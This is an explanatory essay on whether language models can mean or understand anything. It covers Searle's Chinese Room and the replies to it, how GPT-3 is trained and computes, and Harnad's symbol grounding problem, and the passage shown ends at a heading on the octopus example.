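# Can language models mean anything without a body or needs? The Chinese Room, enactivism and the case for machine semantics

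## What is being asked of language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their fluency has intensified an old dispute about whether a machine that handles words can mean anything by them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

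Suppose someone comes home from a long walk in the heat and tells a language model that their mouth is dry and their head aches. The model replies that they are probably dehydrated and should drink some water. They do, and they feel better, but at least three questions remain. Does the word "water" in the reply refer to actual water? Does the model understand what it wrote? Does water matter at all to the model, as it does to the walker? Someone who asks whether a model "means what it says" may be asking any of these.

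Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A notice on a gym wall that reads "Drink water" refers to water, but nobody thinks the notice understands it. A reader of Greek myths understands "Zeus", although there is no Zeus for the name to refer to. Water matters a great deal to a dehydrated dog, although the dog has no word for water and cannot understand a sentence about it.

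It is harder to find an example of understanding in something to which nothing matters, because every creature that uncontroversially understands language also has needs. A vet understands that chocolate poisons dogs even though it is no danger to her, so a person can understand something that neither threatens nor benefits her. But other things do matter to the vet. Whether a system to which nothing matters could understand anything is one of the main points in dispute, and a definition cannot settle it.

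"Understand" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. It says the models show a good deal of abstraction and transfer between tasks but lack the human kind of understanding. Two people can therefore agree on everything the model did for the walker and still disagree about whether it understood, if they are using the word in different senses.

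### Syntax, semantics, reference and aboutness

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols stand for. A clerk who knows no Finnish can still file Finnish invoices in alphabetical order, because the job depends only on the shapes of the letters. Knowing that *vesi* means water is a matter of semantics. Logicians routinely specify symbols and the rules for combining them, and supply an interpretation separately, if at all.

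Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate it with two cases. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, a friend taking a logic class texts the same sentence. The friend is wrong, since Gödel proved it, but his text still refers to Peano, whereas the ants' trail doesn't refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to something by using them, and they address only the first question.

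Meaning involves more than reference. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of "renate" (a creature with kidneys) and "cordate" (a creature with a heart). The two words apply to exactly the same animals, but calling a sheep a renate says something different about it from calling it a cordate. Some expressions may have meaning but no reference, such as "was born" on the usage that *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) adopts.

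Words can be about something, and so can mental states and objects. Philosophers call this property intentionality. Speaks's examples include the needle of a car's fuel gauge, the blue line on a map that represents a river, and a belief about the weather in South Bend, Indiana. The term can mislead newcomers because it has no special connection with doing things intentionally. An intention to finish an article has intentionality because it is about a future action, but beliefs, fears and street signs have it too. A philosopher who denies that a model has intentionality is denying that its states are about anything, whether or not the model pursues goals.

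A blue line on a map is about a river because people drew it and read it that way. Its intentionality, or aboutness, is derived from the mapmakers and their readers. A hiker's belief that the river is high does not seem to need a reader. Philosophers who accept this contrast say the belief has original intentionality, which Speaks defines as intentionality that cannot be explained in terms of other intentional things. Many of these philosophers also explain language through thought, holding that a sentence means what it does because of what speakers intend to convey with it.

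For the philosopher John Searle, a computer's states have at most derived intentionality, meaning that people can interpret them as being about something, just as they interpret a written sentence. On that view, the walker's reading of the reply is enough to make it about water, and the dispute is over whether the system contributes any aboutness of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Daniel Dennett held that all intentionality is derived, including people's, and that talk of beliefs and desires is a tool for predicting behaviour. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett's arguments fail to show that the contents of thoughts are derived. If Dennett is right, a model's lack of original intentionality cannot count against it, because its users have none either.

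### How a language model works

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a convenient example because later systems largely keep its design and *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains its workings step by step. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. "Elephants don't play" becomes five tokens. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and assigns each one a vector, a list of 12,288 numbers that gives the token a position in a space of that many dimensions.

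A token's position in vector space reflects which words appear near it in text. An older method illustrates this by counting how often one word appears near another. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice. "Strawberry" has a similar profile, so the vectors of the two fruits point in similar directions, although the program was given no definition of a fruit. GPT-3 learns its vectors through training rather than counting, but they are also based on which words occur together.

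The vectors then pass through 96 blocks of arithmetic. In each block, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, so "bank" can have a different vector after "river" than after "savings". A neural network then transforms the result. After the last block, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

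All these steps depend on the model's weights, 175 billion adjustable numbers in the case of GPT-3, which start out random. Training goes through a huge body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that in fact came next, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The quantity that training drives down is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

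where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it on the basis of the tokens before it. Take the sentence "She was thirsty, so she drank a glass of water", and suppose that an untrained model gives "water" a probability of 0.02 at the end. With natural logarithms, that position adds about 3.9 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds about 0.2. Nothing in the formula concerns thirst, or truth. All that counts is the token that some person happened to write next, and GPT-3's training text came to about 300 billion tokens.

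A language model's weights have to compress the text it is trained on into something that also works on new sentences. The model is not a table of word frequencies. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that no amount of text could fill such a table, since most passages of any length have never occurred before. What the weights end up containing is an empirical question.

Developers then train the model further. In one common method, people rate its answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and training shifts the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers instead, giving, for example, +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. A finished chatbot is therefore not purely a predictor of what people would have written, because its training also favoured answers that raters liked or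 that passed the checks.

The model's weights are fixed before the walker types a question, and nothing in the prompt changes them. The output will reflect new facts or worked examples that a user puts in the prompt, but the model keeps no trace of the exchange beyond the text itself. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

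*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns against inferring that a calculation over vectors refers to nothing, because this ignores the internal organisation that training on human language produces. It also warns against inferring from an hour's conversation that a language model must refer to things, since the model is still a numerical mechanism.

### Images, tools and the text-only case

The systems in use in 2026 do much more than continue a text. Many take in images and sound. The software cuts a picture into small patches and treats each patch like a word, so the basic design hardly changes. Van Duijn and colleagues also describe the harness, a program around the model that lets it run code, browse the web and call other software. The harness repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until a task is finished, with no person steering each step. An agent of this kind that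 deletes a file and then fails to open it has had some feedback from the world on its use of "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues add that this feedback arrives mostly as text and "without physical stakes".

The clearest test case for the question of meaning is a text-only model, one whose training and input contain no images, sound or robot data. When a system with a camera correctly describes a glass of water, it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from words and how much from images. A text-only model has only words to learn from, so if it understood "water", understanding would not require perception. Its failures are harder to interpret, since they might come from the lack of senses or from some other defect.

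Philosophers long had to imagine a case like this. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, discusses "pure thinkers", beings that think without any senses, and considers Zoe, a character invented by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. Zoe is not quite a pure thinker, because she had sensory experiences in the past. So did people who have lost a sense. A text-only model has no sensory past, though whether it thinks is part of the question.

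Language models are a clean test case only with respect to their input. People with bodies wrote the training text and rated the models' answers, and many of the writers described things they had seen, tasted or touched. The parties disagree about how much of the writers' contact with the world the text conveys.

### Homeostasis and the sensorimotor loop

Much of the case against language models rests on two things that animals have and a text-only model lacks. The first is homeostasis, which keeps a system's internal conditions within the limits it needs to survive. When the walker sweats, the blood becomes more concentrated. Brain cells respond to the change, a hormone makes the kidneys hold back water, and the walker feels thirsty until they drink. A thermostat also keeps a quantity within limits, but a cold room doesn't damage it, whereas a body that fails to regulate its water dies.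 The second is the sensorimotor loop, in which movement changes what an animal senses, and what it senses guides its next movement. As the walker lifts the glass, they adjust their grip to its weight and slow the tilt when they see the water nearing the rim. A text-only model has a loop of sorts, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input, but the token returns unchanged because there is no glass or water in between to affect it.

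### The positions

In his Chinese Room argument, published in 1980, Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding, because programs work on syntax and syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Defenders of grounding hold that symbols explained only by other symbols have no meaning until some of them connect with perception and action. Enactivists trace meaning to life, because they think things have significance only for a being that has to keep itself in existence by its own activity. Barandiaran and Almendros argue on such grounds that a language model has no norms or goals of its own.

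Other philosophers think a model's words may already have meaning. Inferentialists hold that the rules for using an expression fix its meaning, and that a speaker can follow those rules without any perceptual link to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) defends this view. Conceptual-role theorists hold that a concept's meaning consists largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. Externalists such as Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a community's word is connected to its object by a history of use, and that a model trained on the community's texts may inherit that connection. Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan developed for biological creatures, makes content depend on function, so a state represents water if its function is to be present when water is. Whether training can give a model's internal states functions in this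 sense remains open.

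## Searle's Chinese Room argument and the replies to it

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for testing theories of the mind. His main example was the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, who had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people would infer that he didn't, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

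Schank used "understand" in a fairly modest sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that a program could build a chain of causes representing the story's events. Searle meant the literal sense, in which he understands English well, German badly and Chinese not at all, and his car and adding machine understand nothing.

### The room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes and handing certain characters back. They call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually he and the programmers who write the rules become so skilled that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also gets stories in English and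 answers questions about them in the ordinary way. To the people outside, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

In the Chinese Room, Searle takes the place of the computer. He has the same program as Schank's machine, so if the program were enough for understanding, he would understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short version of the argument. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese. But Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

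Most of the difficulty comes from the ambiguity of the word "system". Searle counts himself as the system that runs the program, but someone might equally count Searle together with his rules, paper and characters.

The thought experiment concerns whether the man understands Chinese and does not address whether the words refer to anything. Some early critics pointed out that the characters in the room are Chinese, so they mean something whether or not the man knows it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle answered that this meaning is only derived and exists in the minds of the Chinese speakers outside. A critic could accept that and still hold that the room's answers about hamburgers refer to hamburgers.

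### The argument from axioms

Searle later presented the argument without relying so directly on the story. In the 1990 version, he starts from three axioms:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.

He concludes that programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The claim that programs are formal is true of a program printed on paper, but a computer running the program is a physical process in which voltages cause other voltages. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point with a parody, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle's 1980 paper already contained a partial answer, which is that a machine's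 physical properties are not part of the program, because the same program could run on water pipes or on a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. That answer works against anyone who thinks the program is enough for understanding whatever it runs on, but who also agrees that water pipes can't understand. Someone who thinks the right pattern of causes would produce understanding even in water pipes has no reason to concede.

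Searle's critics mostly dispute his claim that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics. Few dispute that minds have contents, although Dennett denies that those contents are original in Searle's sense. The practice of logicians supports Searle's claim about syntax. But as the philosopher Georges Rey points out, symbols can have a meaning that the rules for handling them never mention. The clerk's Finnish invoices are about money that somebody owes, even though the clerk files them without regard to that. So even if syntax is not enough, a system that works entirely by syntax may have semantics from another source, such as the causal connections among its internal states or between those states and the world.

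Searle therefore denies only that anything could understand solely by running a program. He accepts that a digital computer could think, because he believes that brains can also be described as running some program. A language model runs a program, but it was also trained on what people wrote, and the three axioms don't settle whether that training contributes any meaning.

In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that computation exists only relative to an observer. Somebody could map the movements of molecules in a wall onto the steps of WordStar, an early word processor, and so describe the wall as running it. Block, Chalmers and others replied that a computer, unlike a wall, would have gone through different states, as the program specifies, if its input had been different. For example, typing a different letter into WordStar changes what appears on the screen. This reply seems right,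 but Searle's argument from axioms doesn't depend on the claim that computation is relative to an observer.

### The system and the virtual mind

Defenders of the systems reply to Searle say that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man does not. The system includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the store of characters. Rey compares the man to a computer's central processing unit.

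Searle replies by having the man memorise the rules and the characters, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system is now inside him, yet he still doesn't know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers. Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand, the system can't either, because the system is just a part of him.

That last step doesn't follow, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, which he says depends on brain modules solving equations that most fielders couldn't solve themselves. Ned Block and David Cole argue that the man who memorised the rulebook would resemble a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in the same head.

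Searle anticipated this kind of reply and objected that the two subsystems are not even remotely alike, since the English one knows that the story is about hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the characters, and his critics are asking whether the Chinese subsystem knows something he doesn't. Searle does better when he asks why anyone should believe that it does. The only evidence is that the answers are good, and he designed the experiment to test whether good answers are enough to show understanding. So the systems reply shows that the system could understand even if the man doesn't, but it gives no independent reason to think that it does.

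In his own version, the virtual mind reply, Cole suggests that running the program might create a new agent, distinct from both the man and the room, much as one games console can run two characters with different abilities. This agent, rather than the room as a whole, would be what understands Chinese. Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about what happened in a restaurant, but a system that passed for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", and its answers wouldn't give Searle's height or breakfast. Cole also imagines a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean. Each answerer denies knowing the other's language, and they have different memories. If there are any minds here, there seem to be two, and neither is Searle's.

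Cole has shown that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it isn't the man, so the man's ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence that no one there understands it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thought that Searle had never adequately answered this point. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that carrying out an algorithm could produce a disembodied understanding that the person carrying it out is unaware of. A better reason for caution is that a separate set of beliefs and memories doesn't establish a separate mind. Sherlock Holmes has an address and habits that Conan Doyle never had, but he understands nothing because he doesn't exist. A language model can likewise produce several characters, each with its own habits. Cole's distinction between the machine and the apparent speaker is useful in such cases, but a consistent character is weak evidence that anyone understands.

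### Simulated neurons and the luminous room

In the brain simulator reply, the program contains nothing about restaurants and instead simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads the story. If the simulation doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see how she does. Searle thinks this is an odd reply for a believer in strong AI to make, because the attraction of strong AI was that nobody would need to know how the brain works to know how the mind works.

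Searle answers the brain simulator reply by replacing the rulebook with a set of water pipes. The man opens and shuts valves according to the program, each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and the right answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of neuron firings but lack neurons' power to produce intentional states.

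In the original room, Searle could say from his own point of view that he didn't understand Chinese. Nobody has the point of view of the pipes, so the claim that they don't understand rests on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a case that challenges this intuition, in which surgeons replace the cells of someone's brain, a few at a time, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person keeps talking just as before, but if Searle is right, they eventually stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to believe that any particular chip would make the difference. Searle could say that meaning fades gradually, but it would be strange for the person never to remark on it.

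Even if the brain simulator reply succeeded, it would give little reason to think a language model understands, because a language model doesn't simulate anybody's brain. Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related reply in 1990 that applies better to current models. They agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they blamed its way of computing. A brain instead uses a vast number of simple units working in parallel. Searle responded by imagining a gymnasium full of people who speak only English, each following a small part of the instructions. He found it obvious that they wouldn't understand Chinese, either individually or together. The Churchlands compared the people to neurons, none of which understands English by itself, although the whole brain does.

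They also attacked the use of such intuitions with a case they called the luminous room. Someone who doubts Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves stands in a dark room and waves a magnet. No light appears, so he declares the theory false. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains that the magnet does produce waves, but they are far too slow for people to see as light. Pinker thinks Searle has similarly slowed computation down until nobody would recognise it as understanding.

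The luminous room is a good reason not to conclude that the Chinese Room lacks understanding just because we can't see any in it. But physicists can work out how fast the magnet would have to move to produce visible light, and nobody has a comparable theory of how much computation it takes to produce understanding, or of why any amount would. Searle's 1980 paper also suggests that the two cases differ because a moving magnet has physical effects, whereas he thinks formal symbols have no causal powers beyond producing the next step of the program. His critics would again say that the symbols in a running computer are physical states, with effects like any others. The Churchlands have weakened the support for the claim that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, but they haven't given much reason to think it false.

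### Other minds

People judge whether others understand Chinese by their behaviour, so it can seem unfair to apply a stricter test to a computer. Searle replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thinks the room shows that understanding can't just be computation and its output.

This doesn't help anyone who has to decide about an actual machine. Searle also considers a robot whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. He concedes that we would find it irresistible to credit the robot with intentionality if we knew nothing more about it, but he thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. He says we credit dogs with intentionality because we can't make sense of their behaviour in any other way and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

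An explanation at one level doesn't always exclude an explanation at another. If neuroscientists could explain every word a Chinese speaker says by describing her neurons, nobody would conclude that she had never understood Chinese. Searle needs a reason why a program excludes understanding when neurons don't, and the Chinese Room argument was supposed to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further difficulty that if creatures that understood language behaved exactly like creatures that didn't, natural selection could never have favoured the ones that understood.

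A chatbot's conversation is still weaker evidence of understanding than a person's, because a model trained on what people wrote will produce the sort of thing people say about understanding, whether or not it understands. The same encyclopedia reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words, then, when the questioner brought up Searle, agreed that his argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning. Neither answer is strong evidence of whether it understands. Evidence about how a model works or how it handles unfamiliar tasks is more useful, and the other minds reply gives no reason to ignore it.

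### Causal powers and simulated rainstorms

Searle thinks that machines can understand, because he counts brains as machines. He regards intentionality as a biological phenomenon, like lactation or photosynthesis, that depends on the brain's particular causal powers. Martians with brains made of something else might have it, and so might an artificial machine. Whether they could is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's. Enactivists also connect meaning with biology, but they emphasise an organism's need to keep itself alive, which plays no part in Searle's account.

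Searle reaches the same view from his axioms by adding that brains cause minds. He infers that anything else capable of causing a mind would need causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's. An artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers, and it couldn't do so just by running a program.

Searle thinks that people who expect a computer program to understand have confused a simulation with the thing it simulates. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to leave everyone drenched, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

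A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, but a computer that simulates someone adding 17 and 25 gets 42, which really is the sum. Similarly, Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a person to follow by hand, and that person could produce legal moves without knowing that the symbols had anything to do with chess. Arguably, the person and the instructions together played chess. Searle would reply that the adding machine has no idea that "42" means 42. He may be right, but his reply shows that the rainstorm comparison depends on a prior view of what understanding is. People who think understanding consists of handling information in certain ways will class it with addition and chess, and the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds.

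Searle never says which of the brain's causal powers matter. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), objects that "biological causal power" names a kind of material without identifying which of its properties matters. The brain might need to track the structure of the world, monitor its own states, produce conscious experience, or do some combination of these. If the relevant property is tracking structure, Kim argues, other materials seem able to do that too. If it is experience, then Searle's claim is really about consciousness. The philosopher Margaret Boden made a similar objection in 1988. She argued that the information brain cells carry is what matters for psychology, and that their biochemistry matters only because it lets them carry it.

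Searle can reply that he doesn't need to know which powers produce understanding to know that running a program is not enough. A farmer can be sure that a drawing of a cow won't give milk without knowing how lactation works. But the farmer can also check whether a real animal gives milk, while Searle offers no comparable test for a new kind of machine, because "causal powers equivalent to the brain's" amounts to "whatever it takes to produce a mind". In later work he connected intentionality with consciousness, and in 2010 he described the Chinese Room as having shown that a program is not sufficient for either. The 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing, and its argument doesn't directly support the later claim.

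### Whether the rulebook fits a trained network

Schank's team wrote its scripts by hand, whereas GPT-3's weights came from training, and some critics think this difference defeats Searle's argument. *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, an essay in the newsletter Nonzero, argues that a language model has semantics because its vectors map words by their meanings. The essay illustrates this with a graph of animals, on which the tiger scores 10 for both lethality and speed, and the rattlesnake scores 8 for lethality and 3 for speed.

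On that graph, though, much of the meaning comes from the axis labels, which the reader already understands. A model's dimensions have no labels, so the numbers place words only in relation to other words. Nonzero raises this objection itself and replies that some models also take in images, but that reply doesn't help with text-only models.

Kim argues, more carefully, that Searle's conclusion feels obvious because of an outdated picture of how computers work, but doesn't claim to have refuted Searle or to have shown that language models understand. In that picture, a designer writes all the rules in advance, and the symbols have no relations to one another except those stated in the rulebook. A trained network learns its own rules, and in doing so places related words near one another. The picture also includes a man who can't tell what sort of thing he is processing, so a question about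 emotions and a question about geography are the same to him.

Kim thinks language models depart from this part of the picture too, and cites experiments by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Lindsey added the pattern associated with a concept such as "telescopes" to a model's internal activity and checked whether the model's reports about itself named that concept. Under the best settings, the most capable model succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, well above the rate when he added random patterns. Kim also describes a study by Song and colleagues, who looked for a different kind of self-knowledge in 21 open-source models. They found no evidence that a model's answers about language predicted its own probabilities better than those of a comparable model. So there is real but patchy evidence that models have some access to their own states.

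Kim is right that the man with his book is not much like a neural network. But a model's rules are still fixed while it is in use, and Searle's argument was not limited to the sort of rules that Schank used. He wrote that "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer" would not be enough, because a person could follow them without understanding anything.

That is true of a language model too. The calculation that produces the probabilities of the next token, known as a forward pass, consists of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. A man with enough paper could do it for a Chinese text and then pick the token with dice, and he wouldn't learn any Chinese. If somebody added the pattern for "telescopes" to his figures, he might eventually write down the Chinese word for telescopes without knowing it.

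So Searle can rebuild the room around a trained network, but the systems reply applies to the new version too. A man can copy out a list of coordinates without realising that they trace the coast of Portugal, and the list still contains the shape of the coast. Likewise, whatever training has put into the weights is also on the paper of the man in the room, whether or not he can see it. We can't tell from his ignorance how much structure the network has, or whether having such structure amounts to understanding.

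### Doing the arithmetic by hand

Barandiaran and Almendros estimate how long this would take. Their example is GPT-3 reading a 1,750-token essay and writing a 250-token summary. They count one operation per weight for each token, or 350 trillion operations in total. They treat each operation as multiplying two five-digit numbers and allow ten seconds for it. At 40 hours a week, the job would take around 500 million years.

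That figure covers the whole essay and the whole summary, so it is easy to misread as the time needed for a single word. The same assumptions give the following breakdown:

| Task | Operations | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Processing one token | 175 billion | about 234,000 |
| Reading the 1,750-token essay | 306 trillion | about 409 million |
| Writing the 250-token summary | 44 trillion | about 58 million |
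| Training GPT-3 | 314 sextillion | about 420 quadrillion |

The man would therefore need about 409 million years to produce the first token of the summary. If the walker with the headache had described their symptoms in 20 tokens, he would need nearly five million years to produce the first token of advice. The separate calculations for training would take him about 30 million times the age of the universe. These figures are all underestimates, because they leave out the additions and assume that he multiplies faster than one of the two researchers, who took a few minutes to do a five-digit multiplication.

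Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump" and later objected to how slowly it would run. He considered speed essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond may die. The man with his pencil fails that test, though a computer doing the same calculation in seconds might pass it. But this is a point about practical intelligence, not the understanding Searle was asking about. Maudlin argues that extreme slowness doesn't rule out thought. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

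Barandiaran and Almendros instead conclude from the numbers that an intuition that works at one scale may not be reliable at one many orders of magnitude larger. This seems correct about part of Searle's argument. Scale makes no difference to whether the man learns Chinese, since no single multiplication tells him what a character means and there is no reason to think that 350 trillion of them would. But it does matter to the further judgement that nothing else in the arrangement understands. People who find that obvious are usually picturing a man with a book for a few minutes, and they have no idea what 350 trillion steps would look like as a whole.

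Searle's answer to the systems reply has the same problem. Reading GPT-3's weights aloud at one per second would take more than 5,500 years. A man who had memorised them and could calculate with them in his head would be so unlike anyone who has ever lived that it is hard to be confident about what was going on inside him.

The numbers don't support the opposite conclusion either. Barandiaran and Almendros mention an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of those 350 trillion operations in about a second. On that estimate, working through one second of a Chinese speaker's brain activity by hand would also take hundreds of millions of years. The work would look just as meaningless to the man doing it, even though the speaker understands Chinese. Calculating a hurricane's behavior by hand would take a long time too, and a hurricane understands nothing. To decide whether a language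 model is more like the speaker or the hurricane, we would need to know what gives symbols their meaning.

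## The view that words need perception and action behind them

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) imagined a person who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese-only dictionary. Each word is defined only by more words they don't understand, and eventually they return to words they have already looked up. Harnad thought the same was true of any system whose symbols lead only to other symbols. People can interpret what the system produces, but the interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He wanted to know how a system's symbols could be grounded, that is, connected to the things they stand for by something other than more symbols.

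Harnad was more hopeful than Searle. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle's argument also covers neural networks, whereas Harnad's problem concerned older AI systems that handled symbols by explicit rules. Harnad made neural networks part of his proposed solution.

A passing horse casts a pattern on the eye, and the brain forms something like a copy of it, which Harnad calls an iconic representation. Comparing these copies is enough to tell one sight from another, but recognising a horse as a horse takes a categorical representation, a detector for the features that horses share and other animals lack. Some detectors are innate, and a neural network could learn others from examples. The word "horse" then names whatever sets off the detector. Once a system has enough of these names, it can learn the rest from definitions. Someone who can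 recognise horses and stripes can learn from one sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra they see.

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) adds that grounding blocks Searle's argument. Searle could take a chatbot's place by working through its program, but he couldn't become a robot that way, because sensing and moving are more than computation. Harnad also thinks understanding a sentence feels like something. He admits that nobody can explain why a robot that did everything people do with words and things would also need that feeling.

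### How few words need grounding

Harnad's group has worked out how many words a reader must already know for a dictionary to teach them the rest. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", someone who knows neither word is stuck, but learning either one another way gives them both. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) drew whole dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. A set of words is a grounding set if a reader who knows them can learn every other word through definitions alone. A set meets this condition exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions, like the one between "big" and "large".

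They first removed the words that don't help to define any others, and repeated this until no such words were left. They called what remained, about a tenth of each dictionary, the Kernel. Then they searched the Kernel for the smallest grounding set.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 | 1.5% |
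| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 | 1.5% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 | 1.3% |

For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing produced sets that were only close to the smallest possible. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are meant for people with a limited vocabulary, and their publishers say the definitions use only 2,000 words. The researchers found that the definitions also use other words, but that fewer than 500 would be enough in principle.

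In practice a reader would need far more. The researchers counted only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order and grammatical words such as "if". Dictionary definitions are also rough. "A round, red fruit" could describe an apple or a cherry. Harnad himself warns against concluding that a child could ground a thousand words and learn the rest of the language from definitions.

A reader who knows the right 373 words can break every circle of definitions in the Cambridge dictionary. On Harnad's view, a text-only model starts with none, so it can't break any of the circles, however small the required number is. A system with some connection other than text to a few hundred well-chosen things could learn most of the rest through words.

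The counts show that a reader must know some words without looking them up, but not that the reader must learn those words through perception, as the researchers assume. The words in the smallest sets don't fit this assumption especially well. At least half of each set comes from the Core, the densely interconnected centre of the Kernel, and those words tend to be less concrete than other Core words. Many of them stand for things that are hard to point at. Harnad can reply that a dictionary doesn't reproduce the order in which anyone learns a language, and that a child may have reached the abstract words from concrete ones. But then the evidence for sensory grounding has to come from studies of children rather than from dictionaries.

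### Harnad on language models

*Language Writ Large* is a dialogue between Harnad and GPT-4, in which Harnad says that GPT-4 understands nothing and that he is surprised by how well it does. He imagines a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. The castaway could learn by trial and error which features mark the poisonous ones, which Harnad calls direct grounding. Someone who already knew could instead describe the features, which he calls indirect grounding, but this would work only if the castaway knew what the words in the description referred to.

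GPT-4 lacks direct grounding. Harnad argues that it lacks indirect grounding too, because a description can't ground a new word for a system that has no grounded words. He describes its definitions as hanging from "verbal skyhooks". A castaway can still learn from GPT-4 which mushrooms to avoid, just as they could from a field guide, because the castaway knows what the words stand for.

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad says an ungrounded system can give such good advice because it cheats, using a superhuman quantity of text written by people whose words are grounded. He had earlier wondered about another possibility. The sentence "The cat is on the mat" doesn't look like a cat on a mat, but the patterns across an enormous number of sentences might resemble the patterns in what they describe. If they do, a model's vectors would have something in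 common with the iconic representations of his 1990 solution, except that people did the sensing for the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly ask whether vectors learned only from text are ever about dogs or rainstorms. Harnad would still insist that the model can't do anything with a mushroom. This is true, but it makes the ability to sort and handle things part of the definition of grounding, and someone who thinks resemblance or causal connection is enough has no reason to accept that definition.

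### The octopus

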